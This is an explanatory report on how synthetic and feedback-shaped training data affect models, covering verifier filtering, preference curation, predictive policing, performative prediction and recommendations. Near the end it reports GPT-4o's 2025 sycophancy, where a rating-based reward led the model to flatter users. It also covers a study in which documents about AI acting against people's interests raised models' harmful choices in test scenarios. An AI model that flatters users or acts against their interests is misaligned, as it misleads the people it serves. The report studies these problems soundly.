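### Has contamination harmed deployed models so far?

Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues built the South Slavic collections from 2021–22 and 2024 with nearly the same pipeline, which allows an unusually direct comparison of the web before and after chatbots became common. They inspected the 250 domains that contributed the most texts and removed those that consisted mainly of machine translation, automatically generated text or badly encoded characters. These domains accounted for 1 percent of texts in the 2021–22 crawl and 15 percent in the 2024 crawl. They think text generators are the likely cause of the increase.

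The two figures are not perfectly comparable, since the team checked only Slovenian and Croatian in the first round and all seven languages in the second. The comparison shows that cleaning web data has become more work. It does not show that models have become worse, because it covers the texts rather than models trained on them, and the team removed the bad domains before releasing the collection.

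Leading models' scores on broad capability tests rose while machine-generated text spread across the web, which counts against a general collapse. But developers also used more computation and improved their filters and post-training during those years, so the rise does not show that the contamination was harmless. The models might have been better with cleaner text, and average scores can hide losses on rare cases.

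The clearest change so far is in style. Pew Research Center found that em dashes on dated web pages published since ChatGPT's release rose from 5.8 to 11.2 per 10,000 words between early 2023 and 2026. Constructions such as "it's not just X, it's Y" nearly tripled but remained rare. Visokay and colleagues expect that if the share of machine-written text keeps growing, future models could write less like people and more like earlier models.

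A developer could look for less visible harm by training matched models, one on a 2021 crawl and one on a 2026 crawl, and comparing them on rare facts that did not change between those years.

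## When does checking self-generated data make it safe to train on?

Recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one. A computer can run a program against a set of tests in seconds, even if a model needed dozens of attempts to write it. If developers train only on outputs that pass such a check, the verifier adds information that the raw output lacked, namely which outputs are right. The verifier may be a test, a proof checker, a person or another model.

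Let $p$ be the share of outputs that are correct before checking, $a$ the rate at which the verifier accepts correct outputs, and $b$ the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. The share of correct outputs among those accepted is

$$\frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)b}.$$

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, 600 of them correctly, and a verifier accepts 90 percent of the correct answers, or 540. If the verifier also accepts 20 percent of the wrong answers, or 80, then 87 percent of the accepted answers are correct. If it shares the model's errors and accepts 80 percent of the wrong answers, or 320, only 63 percent are correct. A verifier that accepts correct and wrong answers at the same rate makes the data set smaller but no more accurate.

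Repeating the check may add little, because the remaining errors are the ones the verifier missed. If the verifier makes the same mistakes each time, it will accept all 80 errors again. A verifier can also make rare examples rarer. If it accepts 90 percent of correct answers to common questions but only 45 percent of those to rare ones, the rare questions lose about half their share of the training set in every round.

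### How accurate does the verifier have to be?

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, trained a small model to calculate eigenvalues, numbers that describe how a matrix transforms space. A computer can calculate these precisely, so every answer can be checked. The model's default answer was within 1 percent of the truth for 20.2 percent of matrices. The model often produced a correct answer without ranking it first. When the researchers had it keep 50 candidate answers for each matrix, at least one was right 60.4 percent of the time, but the candidate it gave the highest probability was right only 19.2 percent of the time.

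The researchers then trained new models on up to 10 million generated examples. Without checking, the new model did worse than the generator, which had learned from only 200,000 real examples. With an exact check, it was nearly twice as accurate as the generator. When an imperfect verifier accepted every correct answer, the new model beat the generator once the verifier accepted fewer than about 54 percent of wrong answers.

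Feng and colleagues also prove that, with two possible labels and unlimited data, a linear classifier becomes as good as any classifier can be if more than half of its training labels are correct after checking. If fewer than half are correct, it learns the exact opposite of the truth. This is the formula above with a threshold of 50 percent.

The theorem seems too strict for the eigenvalue experiment. With a generator that is right 20 percent of the time, the verifier could accept at most a quarter of the wrong answers before errors outnumbered correct answers. In practice, training on data checked by a much weaker verifier was enough to beat the generator. One likely reason is that wrong eigenvalues differ from one another, whereas all wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are the same. Beating the generator is also easier than reaching perfect accuracy.

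A weak verifier's mistakes can do more harm as the amount of training data grows. In one simulation, a model trained on about 10,000 examples selected by a weak verifier performed better than one trained on a larger number selected the same way.

A stronger model isn't necessarily a better verifier. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on an eighth of a collection of news articles with professional summaries, then had it summarise all the articles. They tried three ways of selecting from these summaries for training. Selecting those closest to the professional summaries worked best, and training on an eighth of the generated summaries chosen this way produced a better model than training on all the professional ones. Selecting the summaries that were most predictable to Llama-2 itself also produced a better model than the one that generated them. But selection by Llama-3, which wrote better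 summaries, worked about as well as choosing at random.

Llama-2's success at selecting its own summaries may not be an exception to the need for outside information. Feng and colleagues point out that most of the articles were new to the model, so real information still entered the loop. The selection may also have favoured articles that were easy to summarise. They measured quality by the overlap in individual words with the professional summary, which would not necessarily reveal mistakes about the harder articles.

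### What if the model never finds the right answer?

Even a perfect verifier can't help with a question if the model's attempts are all wrong. *Escaping Collapse* (Amin, Babakniya and colleagues, 2025) studies a procedure that sends such questions to an outside source. In each round, the model answers every question several times, and an exact check keeps the correct answers. The outside source answers the questions the model got wrong every time, and those answers enter the training set unchecked. The next model trains on everything collected so far.

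The outside source can be wrong most of the time. Amin and colleagues prove that the model's error rate on these questions approaches zero as long as some fixed share $\beta$ of the outside answers is correct in every round. Suppose there are 7,000 questions, 10 percent of the outside answers are correct, and the target error rate is 5 percent. If the outside answers get a suitably small weight, the theorem guarantees that the model will, with high probability, reach the target after 58 rounds with 170 attempts per question.

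The procedure works because the check reinforces only correct outside answers. Once the training set contains a correct answer, the next model has a reasonable chance of reproducing it, and the check then confirms it and adds it again with more weight. A wrong answer may also reappear, but the check rejects it each time.

The theorem assumes that the check is always correct and that the model learns its training data perfectly. It also requires the outside source to stay accurate enough as the questions get harder. Human experts who could answer the easiest tenth of a set of programming problems might solve hardly any of the rest. Amin and colleagues acknowledge this, but suggest that people could keep up by correcting the model's almost-correct answers as it improves.

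The researchers tested the idea on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, using school mathematics problems and short programming tasks. The table shows percentages before training and after five rounds.

| Training data | New maths problems solved | New programming tasks solved | Training tasks in programming solved at least once in 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.9 | 27.4 | 69.8 |
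| All of the model's answers | 15.3 | 19.4 | 39.6 |
| Correct answers only | 37.1 | 32.0 | 69.0 |
| Correct answers plus weak data | 44.6 | 32.8 | 84.0 |

Training only on correct answers improved performance, which had otherwise declined. In mathematics, it worked about as well as one round of training on human-written solutions, which reached 36.9 percent.

The last column shows a limit of filtering. When the model trained only on its own correct programs, its success rate on single attempts at training tasks rose from 22.7 to 62.6 percent, but the share of tasks it could solve at least once in 32 tries did not rise. It became more consistent at tasks it could already solve. Adding weak data increased the number of training tasks it could solve but hardly helped with new programming tasks.

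The "outside source" of the weak data, however, was the original Gemma model, not people. It got more attempts at each problem when fewer problems remained. The researchers used an answer key to choose which of its answers to include, and in one version they added as many wrong answers as correct ones. The experiment therefore shows the value of making more attempts at hard problems, but it does not test whether inaccurate human answers would be enough.

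### Outside checks and self-checks

An outside check applies a standard that does not change when the model changes. A test compares a program's output with the required output. A proof checker confirms that each step of a formal proof follows from the rules, however convincing the text around it sounds. Both can miss mistakes. A program may pass three tests and fail on a fourth input, and a valid proof may prove something slightly different from what the user asked.

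In *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (2025), Han, Liang and colleagues propose using labelled data from the first rounds as a fixed standard. They train a filter to select later samples that pull the model's estimates back towards those data. They claim this prevents drift even if the synthetic data set stays the same size, whereas Xu and colleagues found that, without a filter, the data set had to grow faster than linearly. But the proof assumes that sampling noise shrinks to zero, which normally requires the data set to grow at least slowly. Han, Liang and colleagues designed the method for simple distributions such as the bell curve.

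Majority voting is a common self-check. The developer samples many answers to a question and trains on the most frequent one. Suppose the model gives the right answer 40 percent of the time and spreads the remaining 60 percent over ten wrong answers. With enough samples, the vote will almost always pick the right one. But if a common misreading leads to the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, a vote over 25 samples will pick that answer about 85 percent of the time. Training on it would make the mistake more frequent. A model that grades its own answers has a similar weakness, since the gaps in knowledge that caused an error can also hide it. Graders may also favour text that resembles their own.

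*When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) compared several checks on self-generated training data, using four programming models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters. In each of five rounds, a model wrote programs for a fixed set of prompts, a filter selected 5,000 of the programs, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the selection. One outside filter accepted programs that compiled, meaning they followed Python's grammar. Another applied fixed rules about length and repetition. The self-checks kept either the quarter of 20,000 programs that were most predictable to the model or the quarter that it rated most clearly as good.

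The table shows the percentage of problems that the models solved on HumanEval+, a set of programming problems with extensive tests. For each model, it includes only the highest-scoring outside filter and self-check.

| Model | At the start | Five rounds, no filter | Five rounds, best outside filter | Five rounds, best self-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 17.1 | 7.3 | 7.9 | 10.4 |
| StarCoder2-3B | 27.4 | 10.4 | 9.2 | 12.2 |
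| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 37.2 | 4.3 | 9.8 | 12.2 |
| Code Llama-7B | 28.7 | 13.4 | 17.1 | 13.4 |

Every model ended far below its starting score, whichever filter the researchers used. A self-check did best for three of the four models, but its advantage was not reliable on MBPP+, a second set of problems, where StarCoder2 and Code Llama scored higher with no filter than with either filter in the table.

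Song and colleagues conclude that stable training needs outside verification. Their results do not show this directly, because none of their outside filters tested whether a program did what the prompt asked. By the fifth round of the compile-filter loop, 89.8 percent of Qwen's programs passed the filter. Even if all the rejected programs were wrong, removing them would raise the share of correct programs only by a factor of 1.11, for example from 10 to 11.1 percent. The model had learned to write programs that passed the filter, but compiling is a very weak sign of correctness.

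Their evidence about self-checks is more informative. Filters based on the model's own judgement could seem to work well at first and lose their effect later. In the clearest case, the model's ratings of its programs rose while the share of problems it solved fell. Song and colleagues call this a rubber stamp, and prove that a self-check has no effect once the model gives the same rating to everything it is likely to write, which makes $a$ and $b$ equal in the formula.

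Amin and colleagues also trained a model on its own programs for five rounds, but kept only programs that passed tests, and their model improved. This fits the view that a check has to measure correctness. But the two experiments used different models and prompts, and Amin and colleagues trained for only 30 steps per round on programming, compared with 3,000 for Song and colleagues. A direct test would repeat Song and colleagues' loop with a filter that runs each program on hidden test cases.

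### What happens when people choose what they like?

A picture or a poem has no correct answer to check against, so selection usually depends on preference. The image generator Midjourney shows users four images and lets them pick one to enlarge. JourneyDB, a data set for training image models, contains images that users picked this way. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens if each new model trains on such choices.

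They give every output $x$ a reward $r(x)$, a number for how much people like it. When people choose among several outputs, the chance of picking each one is proportional to $e^{r(x)}$. If they choose from a very large number of candidates and the next model learns their choices perfectly, its distribution is

$$p_{t+1}(x)=p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}\!\left[e^{r}\right]},$$

where $p_t$ is the distribution in round $t$ and the denominator keeps the total probability at 1. After $t$ rounds, each output's original probability has been multiplied by $e^{t\,r(x)}$ and rescaled, so small preferences compound.

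For example, suppose 10 percent of a model's pictures have bright colours and the rest have muted ones. If the bright pictures have a reward only 0.5 higher, people choose a bright picture over a muted one just 62 percent of the time, but the share of bright pictures rises to 58 percent after five rounds and 94 percent after ten. Offering fewer candidates slows the change. If people choose between only two pictures at a time, the share reaches 53 percent after ten rounds.

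The average reward rises in every round until all remaining outputs have the highest reward. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the final distribution is the original one restricted to these outputs. Some variety can therefore survive among the outputs people like most, but anything they like even slightly less disappears. A larger synthetic data set would not prevent this, because it would happen even with unlimited samples.

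Mixing in real data each time can stop this. In the example, if half of each training set is the original mix of pictures, the share of bright ones settles at about 19 percent. The model still moves towards what people prefer, but the real data keep bringing back the muted pictures. Ferbach and colleagues prove a limit on how far the model can move from the real data if the synthetic share is small enough. When people choose from four images, as on Midjourney, the proof requires less than a quarter of the training data to be synthetic.

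They tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. In each round, a model generated 50,000 images and a selection procedure kept 2,500. When the reward favoured aeroplanes, the model came to produce almost only aeroplanes. In another experiment, the reward was a separate classifier's confidence about each image, whatever its category. The proportions of the categories still became increasingly unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some categories than others. When two-thirds of the training data were real, the proportions stayed roughly equal and the average reward still rose before levelling off.

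Real data are less protective if someone deliberately manipulates which samples are selected for training. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports that adding a limited amount of real data did not protect a CIFAR-10 model against malicious selection.

The spread of goblin mentions in ChatGPT resembles this process, although the reward came from a training signal rather than users' choices. OpenAI found that mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion in training samples with and without the rewarded "Nerdy" personality. It later found many of these mentions in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with an unusual number of references to raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

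OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured these words and filtered the words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already begun training, and it used the words more often than its predecessor even though it never had the Nerdy personality. The company did not measure how much of the spread came from reused outputs and how much from the model applying a rewarded habit more widely. Filtering by word also needs care, since most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

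### Can models safely rewrite real documents?

A developer can also give a model a real document and ask for a new version, such as a list of questions and answers. The facts then come from the document, and the model mainly changes how they are presented. Developers have pretrained some recent language models on hundreds of billions of synthetic tokens, and rewriting has become a common way to produce such data.

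*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compared rewriting methods by training a new 1.2-billion-parameter model on the results of each, mixed in equal parts with original web text. Each score is an average over 12 tests of knowledge, reading, reasoning, mathematics and tables. The best existing collection of ordinary web text scored 13.8, compared with 15.3 for text rewritten as mathematics problems, 14.8 for tables, 14.5 for frequently asked questions and 14.3 for tutorials.

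Most of the eight older rewriting methods that the team tested did no better than good web text. Only one, which turns documents into varied questions and answers, was clearly better. Paraphrasing a page in the style of Wikipedia scored 13.1. The new formats may have done better partly because they resemble the tests, which included school mathematics problems and questions about tables.

A larger model did not necessarily write better training text. When Niklaus and colleagues trained a 6.2-billion-parameter model on rewritten text, the score for mathematics problems was 16.9 with a 1-billion-parameter generator and 16.7 with a 27-billion-parameter one. This makes sense if the generator mainly rearranges information already on the page. One older method with more complicated instructions did benefit from a 4-billion-parameter generator.

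Rewriting can also help when real text is scarce. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) trained models with 400 million to 2 billion parameters on a tenth of the real text the models would ideally have. The usual solution is to repeat the text, but this soon stops helping. Yu and Xiong instead had small language models rephrase each document or convert it to a different format, and added the new versions to the originals.

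Yu and Xiong trained the rewriting models with three rewards: one for well-written text, one for faithfulness to the source, and one for text that the model in training had not yet learned. Whenever that model stopped improving, they updated the rewriting models and produced new versions of the text. They measured the benefit by how much fresh real text would have given the same performance. By this measure, rewriting was worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as much as repetition. For the two larger models, it did better than the same amount of fresh text, although Yu and Xiong warn that the two are not directly comparable.

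The results depend on the faithfulness check, which is itself a model. For changes of format, Yu and Xiong trained a small judge on 10,000 labels from Google's Gemini, and it matched 95 percent of held-out labels. If Gemini tends to miss a certain kind of error, the judge will probably learn to miss it too. The rewriting models were also trained on much more text than the models in the experiment, so the new versions may contain some information from that text despite the check.

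Neither experiment shows what happens to the tail, because the tests measure average performance on common tasks. A rewritten page may leave out an unusual side effect or a minor place name and still seem faithful. Suppose each rewrite has a 90 percent chance of keeping a rare detail. The chance stays at 90 percent if every version is rewritten from the original document, but falls to 59 percent after five rewrites if each version is based on the previous one. Yu and Xiong always rewrite from the original, and a developer who wants to do the same has to keep the source documents.

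## What happens when a deployed model shapes the data it is next trained on?

People who act on a model's predictions can change outcomes and determine which cases enter the records. For example, a bank sees repayments only from applicants it approved.

### Records that exist only where police look

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to suggest where to send patrols. Officers discover incidents in the districts they visit, and the department adds these to the records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this loop as an urn of coloured balls, where each ball represents a recorded incident and its colour represents the district.

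Suppose districts A and B have the same amount of crime and one recorded incident each. Every day, one officer goes to one of them, chosen with probability equal to its share of the records. If the officer finds a crime, that district gains a record. Otherwise, the records stay the same.

The first new record is equally likely to come from A or B. If it comes from A, then A has two of the three records and a two-thirds chance of getting the next patrol. After two new records, it is equally likely that both came from A, that both came from B, or that one came from each. This pattern continues, so when there are 100 records, A is equally likely to have any number of them from 1 to 99.

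In the long run, A's share of the records settles at a random value $x$. If A started with $a$ records and B with $b$, the probability density of $x$ is proportional to

$$x^{a-1}(1-x)^{b-1}.$$

If each district starts with one record, A's share of patrols is equally likely to settle anywhere from 0 to 1. There is a 50 percent chance that one district ends up with more than three-quarters of the patrols, and a 10 percent chance that A's share ends up between 45 and 55 percent. The share settles because each new record changes it by a smaller amount, not because the department has learned how much crime there is.

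Starting with more records makes the result less random but preserves any imbalance in those records. If A starts with 60 records and B with 40, perhaps because officers used to patrol A more, A's share typically settles within about 5 percentage points of 60 percent.

If one district has even slightly more crime, this urn eventually sends all patrols there, but the shift can take a very long time. Ensign and colleagues give an example in which patrols have a 10 percent chance of finding a crime in one district and an 11 percent chance in the other. If each district starts with one record and we ignore random early variation, the second would still have only about two-thirds of the records after nearly 80 years of daily patrols.

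A feedback loop in predictive policing escalates faster where there is more crime to find. Ensign and colleagues simulated two districts of Oakland, California, with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day. Allocating patrols in proportion to crime would have sent 56.7 percent of them to the busier district, but over 1,000 simulated days the loop moved towards sending all of them there.

Residents' crime reports help because they do not depend on patrols. If reports reflect the true crime rates and count as much as discoveries, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the busier district a long-run share of about 60 percent, which is much closer to the correct figure.

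Their correction discards some crime records. When an officer finds a crime, the department keeps the record with a probability equal to the chance that a patrol goes to the other district. Suppose district A gets 90 of every 100 patrols, district B gets 10, and one patrol in ten finds a crime in either district. Officers find nine crimes in A and one in B. The department keeps a tenth of the records from A and nine-tenths of those from B, so it keeps an average of 0.9 records from each. Alternatively, it can keep every record and give those from heavily patrolled districts less weight. Either way, the records come to reflect the true ratio of crime rates.

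Ensign and colleagues also tested the correction in simulations of PredPol, a commercial policing program. The predictions varied wildly between runs without the correction, but fluctuated around the correct ratio with it, though they were still noisy.

The correction assumes that patrols find crime at its true rate in both districts, and that residents report it at its true rate. If officers in A stop more people for the same behaviour, A will still seem to have more crime after the correction. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that crime reporting is skewed, and warn that their correction may fail when it is. The model also assumes that policing does not affect crime.

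### Predictions that change outcomes

A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call predictions that influence their own targets "performative". They write $D(\theta)$ for the data distribution that results from deploying a model with parameters $\theta$.

Sensitivity measures how strongly the data respond to the model. The data are $\varepsilon$-sensitive if, for any two models,

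$$W_1\big(D(\theta),D(\theta')\big)\le\varepsilon\,\|\theta-\theta'\|.$$

Here $W_1$ is the smallest average distance the data points must move to turn one distribution into the other. A sensitivity of 0.5 means that changing the parameters by one unit moves the data by at most half a unit.

A model is stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model again. It is optimal if no other model has a lower average error on the data that *that* model would produce. With $\ell$ as the error on one example $z$, these definitions are

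$$\theta_{\text{stable}}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\,\ell(z;\theta),\qquad \theta_{\text{optimal}}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

The number $\gamma$ is a lower limit on how sharply the error curves upwards as the parameters change. The number $\beta$ is an upper limit on how quickly the slope of the error changes with the parameters or the data. Both limits must exist, and Perdomo and colleagues construct examples in which retraining never settles because one of the conditions fails.

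For example, a video platform predicts how many minutes people will watch a video, and displays it more prominently if the prediction is high. Suppose the average watch time is 10 minutes plus $e$ times the prediction. If the platform minimises squared error, each new prediction equals the average watch time that the last one produced:

$$\theta_{t+1}=10+e\,\theta_t.$$

The sensitivity is the absolute value of $e$, and $\gamma/\beta$ is 1, so retraining converges if $e$ is between −1 and 1. The table starts from a prediction of 10 minutes.

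| Times retrained | Prediction with e = 0.5 | Prediction with e = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 15 | 22 |
| 2 | 17.5 | 36.4 |
| 3 | 18.75 | 53.7 |
| 10 | 19.99 | 321.5 |

With $e=0.5$, the prediction settles at 20, because 10 plus half of 20 is 20. With $e=1.2$, it grows without limit. In practice, growth would stop when people ran out of time to watch, but by then the platform might have promoted the video far too heavily. A negative $e$ describes self-defeating predictions, such as a forecast of heavy traffic that leads drivers to avoid the road.

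The stable prediction of 20 minutes matches the average time people watch, but the prediction itself causes half of that time. An auditor who compared predictions with outcomes would find no error, however much data the platform provided. To detect the effect, the platform could show the video less prominently to a random group of users and see whether they watched it less.

Such predictions can do much more harm in medicine. Fybish and Susnjak describe models that predict whether a patient will die. A high predicted risk may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies. Suppose a model predicts death for 100 patients, of whom 30 would have survived with treatment. If doctors withdraw treatment from all 100 and they die, the records show 100 correct predictions. The next model, retrained on these records, learns that such patients always die.

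### Why the lowest error may not be the best result

In the video example, the stable prediction is also optimal. Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that the two can differ. Suppose the chance of heads is 70 percent when the forecast is 50 percent, and rises by 0.2 points for each point added to the forecast. The stable forecast is 75 percent, because announcing it makes the chance of heads exactly 75 percent.

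A forecast of 83 percent has a lower average squared error, 0.183 compared with 0.188, even though heads then comes up only 77 percent of the time. The exaggerated forecast makes the coin more predictable, which reduces the error by more than the inaccurate odds increase it. A company that minimised error in this way when forecasting a person's behaviour would be rewarded for making that behaviour more predictable.

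Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close together if the data respond weakly to the model and the error function curves sharply enough. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) emphasise that the two can otherwise be far apart, and develop methods for finding the optimal model directly. These methods reduce prediction error, but lower error does not guarantee that the resulting outcomes are good for people.

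### Which signals does retraining favour?

The condition for convergence seems to rule out cases where a model has a strong influence. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that a small change to the training procedure can make retraining converge even in these cases. Hardt assumes that part of the outcome, such as the quality of a video, does not depend on the model, and calls this part the stable signal.

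One possible change is regularisation, which here means adding a penalty for large predictions. If the stable signal is $s$ and the strength of the penalty is $\delta$, the update becomes

$$\theta_{t+1}=\frac{s+e\,\theta_t}{1+\delta},$$

which converges if the size of $e$ is less than $1+\delta$. With $e=1.2$ and $\delta=0.5$, the 10-minute video from the table settles at a prediction of 33 minutes instead of growing without limit. A better video, with a stable signal of 20 minutes, settles at 67 minutes. Both predictions are too low, because people would then watch for 50 and 100 minutes, but the better video ranks higher. Hardt concludes that retraining preserves the ranking of the alternatives, not their absolute values.

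This result can hold even if the stable signal is weak. In Hardt's example, a click depends 90 percent on how prominently the platform displays an item and 10 percent on the item's quality. Repeated retraining still settles on quality, but slowly, because each round removes only a tenth of the remaining error.

The ranking may be wrong if the model influences some items more than others. Suppose one video has a stable signal of 10 and an $e$ of 0.8, while another has a stable signal of 20 and an $e$ of 0.2. Without a penalty, the predictions settle at 50 and 25 minutes, so the worse video ranks first. Hardt's equations allow for such differences and show that the predictions converge, but they don't show that the resulting ranking is right.

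Hardt also describes a way to separate the signal from the model's influence using three successive predictions. In the table's column for $e=0.5$, the predictions rise by 5 minutes and then by 2.5. The second increase is half the first, so $e$ is 0.5, and subtracting half of the first prediction from the second gives the stable signal, 10. The method works even before the predictions settle, but not if the audience's tastes or the model's influence changed between rounds.

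These results do not solve the policing problem. Hardt assumes unlimited data in which every kind of case still occurs, however rarely. The squared-error model then predicts the average outcome for each kind of case, however often that kind appears. The software in the urn model instead treats the number of records as a measure of crime, so a district with fewer patrols seems safer.

### What can a developer learn from people who have already reacted?

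Developers often test a model on some users before deploying it to everyone. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar et al., 2026) studies how well such a test predicts performance on the whole population when people react to the model. In the worst case, the test group behaves as the model predicted and everyone else does the opposite. For instance, drivers in a trial might follow a navigation app's forecasts, while drivers elsewhere avoid the roads it recommends.

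Rodemann and colleagues derive upper limits on the resulting error. These limits rise with the share of people in the sample whose data change after deployment. An employment agency that helps more people because of a model's predictions therefore has a weaker guarantee about how the model will perform on new clients.

They illustrate this with German employment records from 2012. Of 60,147 people who had lost their jobs, 1,816 had at least one change in their recorded characteristics within 14 days. The theory guarantees, with 95 percent probability, that the average error of a model retrained on the changed data will be at most 0.3 higher on the population than on the sample. Reactions account for 0.29 of that 0.3, and ordinary sampling error for 0.01.

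The guarantee is not very informative, because error is measured by cross-entropy, and always predicting 50 percent scores 0.69. The records also do not show which changes were reactions to a prediction. Rodemann and colleagues therefore call the exercise an illustration, not an application. It shows how much the guarantee weakens, but it does not show that the model became less accurate.

They advise deploying the model trained before anyone reacted, and using the later data to estimate how strongly people react. This gives the best guarantee under their assumptions, but the original model may become outdated if the world changes for other reasons.

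### When does a loop amplify bias?

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) studies loops in which people and models both label new data. In one example, a program tags photos with people's occupations. Some users accept its tags and post the photos online, where the developer later collects them to train the next version.

Suppose the training data contain photos of women in hospital uniforms, two-thirds of them nurses and one-third doctors, and nothing in the photos shows which is which. A program that always picks the most likely tag will tag every woman as a nurse. If half of all new tags come from people and half from the program, the share of nurses in the data rises towards 83 percent. If the program instead assigns tags at random in the proportions it learned, the share stays at two-thirds on average.

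Always choosing "nurse" is still more accurate on the original photos, at 67 percent compared with 56 percent for random tagging. A developer who judged the program only by test error would choose the version that amplifies the bias.

Taori and Hashimoto derive a limit on the amplification. Let $m$ be the number of new examples that people label in each round and $k$ the number that the model labels. If a newly trained model's bias differs from that of its training data by at most $\delta$, its bias always stays within

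$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

of the bias in the original human data. Suppose the model exaggerates the share of nurses by at most 2 percentage points each time it is trained. If people provide a fifth of the new labels, the total amplification can never exceed 10 points. If they provide none, there is no limit.

Taori and Hashimoto call a model with a small $\delta$ consistently calibrated. This property compares the mix of labels a model assigns with the mix in its training data, whereas calibration usually compares a model's confidence with its accuracy. The limit applies to the average over many runs, so a single run can still lose rare labels by chance, as in the counting model, although new human labels can bring them back.

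The experiments mostly fit the theory. In a feedback loop using CIFAR images with an uneven mix of categories, the bias remained stable. When a model labelled who was doing what in a picture, gender bias grew considerably, as the large initial $\delta$ suggested it might. In text generation, toxicity and repetition both increased, but much less when the model sampled its words than when it used beam search.

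The researchers also made beam search more stable by training a language model until it overfitted, meaning it fitted its training examples too closely. Such models can reproduce the mix of labels in their data even when they always choose the most likely output. Developers usually try to prevent overfitting, and this remedy may make the model worse in other ways.

### Recommendations and the records they leave

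Recommendation systems can affect both what data is collected and how users behave. A listener can't click on a programme the app never shows, and may come to like one it shows often. Much of the research on this feedback loop uses simulated users, but a large experiment at Spotify measured the loop's first step with real users.

In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020), Holtz, Carterette and colleagues randomly divided about 900,000 Spotify users in 17 countries into two groups. One group saw podcast recommendations based on their music listening, while the other saw podcasts popular with people of similar age and background. The music-based recommendations increased podcast streams by 28.9 percent. They reduced the variety of podcasts each user streamed by 11.5 percent, but increased the variety across all users by 6.0 percent.

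Because the researchers assigned users to groups at random, the recommendations must have caused these differences. In the resulting records, each listener's interests would appear narrower than if the same person had been in the other group. A model trained on those records might then recommend an even narrower selection. The experiment did not test this, because it compared two ways of recommending podcasts and did not follow a model through repeated retraining.

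The result also shows that a single measure of diversity can mislead. Each person's listening became narrower, but the combined records became more varied because people listened to different things from one another. A developer who monitored only the combined records would have missed the narrowing.

### User ratings that reward flattery

Chatbots can change their training data through the ratings their users give. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, or too ready to flatter and agree with users. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

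In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Rewarding highly rated answers is a form of the selection by preference described earlier, and it can favour flattery because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

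OpenAI's standard tests and a trial with a small number of users had produced good results. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and it went ahead with the release. The user trial was a poor safeguard against sycophancy because people who like flattery when they rate an answer probably also like it in a trial.

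OpenAI's account does not show how much of the change came from the ratings. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, and the company suggested that together they may have caused the problem. It published no experiment that removed only the ratings. The case is still good evidence that a company can release a model with this fault.

Cadei and Internò (2025), in *The Narcissus Hypothesis*, suggest that a similar process affects language models in general. They expect successive models to become more agreeable because of human feedback and the growing number of chatbot conversations in training data. To test this, they collected personality-test results for 31 models released between 2020 and 2025 and combined the results into a score from 0 to 1 for socially desirable answers. The score rose by 0.047 a year.

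This trend does not show that models are becoming more sycophantic. Agreeableness accounts for only about a quarter of the rise. Conscientiousness accounts for about a third, and a conscientious assistant could well correct its users more often. Newer models may also be better at recognising which answers make a good impression. Cadei and Internò acknowledge that undisclosed details of commercial models may confound the results, and their comparison does not separate the effect of a feedback loop from that of other changes in training.

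### Writing about AI as training data

People also write about how AI systems behave, or how they fear these systems will behave, and this writing becomes training data for later models. A model trained on many stories in which AI deceives people may continue a conversation as such an AI would. Its behaviour could then prompt more writing about deceptive AI.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the first half of this loop. They pretrained language models with 6.9 billion parameters and varied how much the data discussed AI and how the AI behaved, by adding synthetic documents about AI systems that acted either as people intended or against people's interests. They then measured how often each model chose the harmful option in test scenarios, which they call its misalignment score.

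Adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered the score from 45 to 9 percent, while adding documents about badly behaved AI raised it. Post-training reduced these differences but did not remove them. The researchers controlled the training data, so this is much stronger evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of existing models.

It is less clear how much ordinary writing about AI matters. The researchers added more synthetic documents than a model would normally encounter, and these may convey a simpler message than the web's mix of news, fiction and research. The models were also small compared with leading commercial ones, which go through much more post-training.

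Choosing an option in a short scenario is also different from acting safely during a long task. A model that has read many accounts of AI making the harmless choice may learn which answer fits the pattern without behaving any better when it has tools and a goal to pursue. A stronger test would give the same models long tasks with opportunities to cause harm, in situations unlike those in the added documents.

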